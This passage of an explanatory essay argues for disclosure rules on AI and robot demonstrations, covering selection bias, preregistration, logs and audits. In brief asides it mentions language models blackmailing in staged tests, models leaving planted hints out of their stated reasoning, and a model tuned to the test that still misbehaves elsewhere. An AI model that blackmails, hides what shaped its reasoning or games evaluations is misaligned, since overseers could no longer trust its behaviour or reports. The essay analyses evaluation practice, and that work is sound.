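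The minders' interventions weaken the record further. If they stepped in because the tea was about to spill on someone, the clean record is evidence about the robot with a minder, but the customer is buying only the robot. In the worst case, all nine interventions prevented an injury, and the robot alone would have hurt someone in nearly a quarter of the runs. The company should therefore report the number of interventions and the reason for each.

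### Adapting the list to other displays

Researchers who stage a test of a language model should report how many times they ran the published scenario and how many scenarios or revisions they tried before settling on it. Anthropic disclosed that it had revised its blackmail prompts repeatedly, but giving the number of revisions would have shown readers how hard the behaviour was to find.

Engineers can test the link between a display and a decision. If they delete a chair from the tea robot's object list and the robot then walks into the chair, the list guides its movements. If it still avoids the chair, it must be getting the information some other way, and the map is weaker evidence of what the robot will do. A carmaker with an end-to-end system could run a similar test on the outputs behind its screen and publish the result.

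A company that cites a model's reasoning as evidence of safety should state whether the text is raw, who or what summarised it if not, and how often the same version of the model disclosed its use of planted hints in tests. The statement "the reasoning showed no sign of deception" is weak evidence if the model usually leaves out what influenced it.

The number of items disclosed should depend on the claim. Someone who says only that a robot can carry tea is making an existence claim, and needs to show that the run was genuine. That requires disclosing the version, the interventions and the edits, along with some outside check, but not the number of attempts. A claim that the robot carries tea reliably or safely requires the number of attempts too. Campaigners who call a car dangerous should likewise publish the number of attempts.

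### Two disclosures from late 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, rather than only the best dozen. They contain solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Readers can therefore work out that it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them, with little human help.

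The 9 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because it combines full solutions with partial progress and depends on which problems OpenAI chose. The same percentage would be a far greater achievement on the most famous open problems than on minor ones. Outsiders also can't repeat the exercise because OpenAI has not released the model.

None of this matters much for the individual results. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the papers, or roughly 325, have proof code that a computer can check. Anyone can run such a proof through Lean, a program that accepts it only if every step follows. A proof that passes is correct even if OpenAI discarded a thousand failures to get it. Readers only have to check that the statement in the code matches the problem in the title.

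The remaining 400 or so papers depend on human readers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is 0.4 per cent of the total, but one day is too short to establish the final error rate. Publishing everything at once at least let other people look for mistakes.

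On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and does not describe the methods. Publishing the methods would have been the easiest way to prove the claim, but it could also have helped attackers.

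Readers don't have to rely entirely on the companies, though. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. The two companies also made their findings separately, and both brought forward their own move to newer encryption standards. The expense of doing so makes it less likely that they invented the story.

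| Question | Mathematics release | Cryptographic findings |
|---|---|---|
| How many attempts were there? | About 4,000 problems | No public figure |
| Can readers check the results? | Yes, by computer for about 45 per cent of papers | No |
| Who else has confirmed them? | Anyone who runs the proof code | Britain's cybersecurity agency |
| What is the best-supported claim? | The model proved particular theorems | The weaknesses exist |

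The agency's confirmation is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, but it does not establish how much the models did without human help or how often they would find such weaknesses again. The companies also said there was no immediate threat to the public, and the British agency agreed, but readers have only the judgement of these bodies to support that safety claim. Because no algorithm was named, people had to guess what was affected. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and people learned only from a newspaper report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

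### Secrecy and cost

Disclosing most of the nine items would neither reveal trade secrets nor help attackers, though companies may object on those grounds. A competitor learns nothing about a robot's software from the fact that 26 of 40 runs succeeded, and knowing that a film is playing at four times normal speed doesn't help an attacker. Known failures are more sensitive, because attackers could use a list of phrasings that get past a model's safeguards.

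SB 53 contains a reasonable compromise for such cases. A developer may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. A company could apply the same rule to a display. For example, it could state that it withheld four successful attacks and gave them to the UK AI Security Institute, which would be far more informative than leaving them out without comment.

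The cost objection is weak when a company only has to report how many runs it made, since a company that has already made 40 runs can count them for almost nothing. The objection is strong for rare harms, because making 30,000 runs to support a claim about injuries could cost more than a small company has. But no one is obliged to make that claim. Warren dealt with a similar complaint from advertisers who said they couldn't show certain tests truthfully on television. He replied that, if so, television was the wrong medium for that kind of commercial. A small robot company could still publish its film and say that the robot can carry tea.

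A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that penalties for misleading statements give AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair criticism of a ban on its own, but the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the danger, and large developers must still publish their frameworks and test summaries. Silence would do less damage in promotional films, because a clip published without figures leaves viewers with the same weak evidence they have now.

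### Whether anyone would read the labels

Many viewers would ignore a disclosure, especially one outside the frame, such as the playback speed in the title of the Berkeley towel-folding video or Google's notes under its Gemini video.

Exact figures on the picture may work better. In some of the experiments on selection neglect, people made fewer mistakes when they knew the precise selection rule or saw an on-screen reminder of what was missing. Those experiments used urns and lists of numbers, which are much less distracting than a robot pouring tea, so the effect on people watching a real demonstration may be smaller.

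Labels can also work when only a few people read them carefully. A journalist who sees "26 of 40" can put it in the headline, a competitor can challenge it, and a regulator can compare it with the company's records. A false number is easier to punish than a misleading impression, because someone can prove it false.

### How companies could game the rule

Who picks the clips matters more than how many a company shows. The simplest regulation, requiring companies to show more clips, would achieve little if they could choose them from a large archive. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, seeing more pieces of evidence did not help receivers when the sender had 50 to choose from, and a company may have thousands of hours of footage.

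A company could also disclose every item on the list and still mislead. It might call its bad runs rehearsals, choose 40 tidy flats instead of ordinary homes, or release a trivial update to reset the count to zero. It could describe a robot as autonomous when a person chooses each task and software does the rest. Language model developers can train on scenarios that resemble the published test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero this way but still misbehaved elsewhere.

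Clear definitions prevent some of this. The rules could count every run after a stated date as an attempt, require the company to name the people or homes it excluded, and make it report results for both the previous version and the new one. But definitions can't cover every trick, so the way evidence is collected also has to limit the company's choices.

### Sampling, preregistration, logs and outside tests

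| Method | Suits | Main way to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Films and published transcripts | Keeping bad runs out of the pool |
| Preregistration | Success rates and staged tests | Registering many series and publicising one |
| Full logs for regulators | Crashes and other incidents | Delaying, or handing over only some of the records |
| Independent testing | Safety claims about a product on sale | Choosing a friendly tester or tuning the system to the test |

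Random sampling is the easiest way to improve on a highlight reel. If an outsider drew three clips at random from the tea robot's 40 runs, there would be only about a 26 per cent chance that all three were successes, so viewers would usually see at least one failure. Random sampling is much less useful for revealing rare failures. If a robot injures someone once in 1,000 runs, three random clips have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including the injury.

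Preregistration means publishing the test plan, including the number of runs, the definition of success and the version of the system, before the runs begin. It prevents a company from stopping once the results look good or redefining success afterwards. For staged tests, researchers could search freely for a revealing scenario, then register it and run it on models they had not used in the search. This would make comparisons between models fairer.

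Registration works only if the register is public and complete. A robot that succeeds half the time has about a 4 per cent chance of reaching 26 successes in a series of 40. If the company registered five series and publicised only the best, the chance would rise to about 19 per cent. Private trial runs are harder to stop. A company could register its plan after learning that it would probably succeed, much as the Central Electricity Generating Board already expected its flask to survive. The result would still be genuine, but the company would have been free to choose which test to register.

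Full logs are the only one of these methods that can show why a system acted as it did. They also give regulators the evidence while keeping a company's secrets from competitors. In the Cruise case, officials needed footage from every camera and the software's own records within days, without a presenter choosing the view, and they needed staff who could interpret them. A disclosure duty would have to provide for all of this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't go this far. Large developers regularly send state officials a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, so officials begin with the company's own account, as Cruise's regulators did.

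Independent testing is the best of the four for a claim that a product is safe, because an outsider chooses the cases, counts the failures and has less reason to want a good result. The tester still needs access to the version that customers use and enough runs to support the claim. If the company pays for the test and can veto publication, it may discard bad reports as it would discard bad takes of a demonstration. A contract could prevent this by requiring the tester to publish the result, good or bad, and mark any redactions.

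Illinois has taken a step in this direction. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the state's law with those of California and New York, but Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can establish whether a company followed its own safety framework, but that doesn't show that its models are safe. If the framework calls for 40 runs, an auditor can confirm that the company made all 40 without learning anything about a harm that happens once in 10,000 runs.
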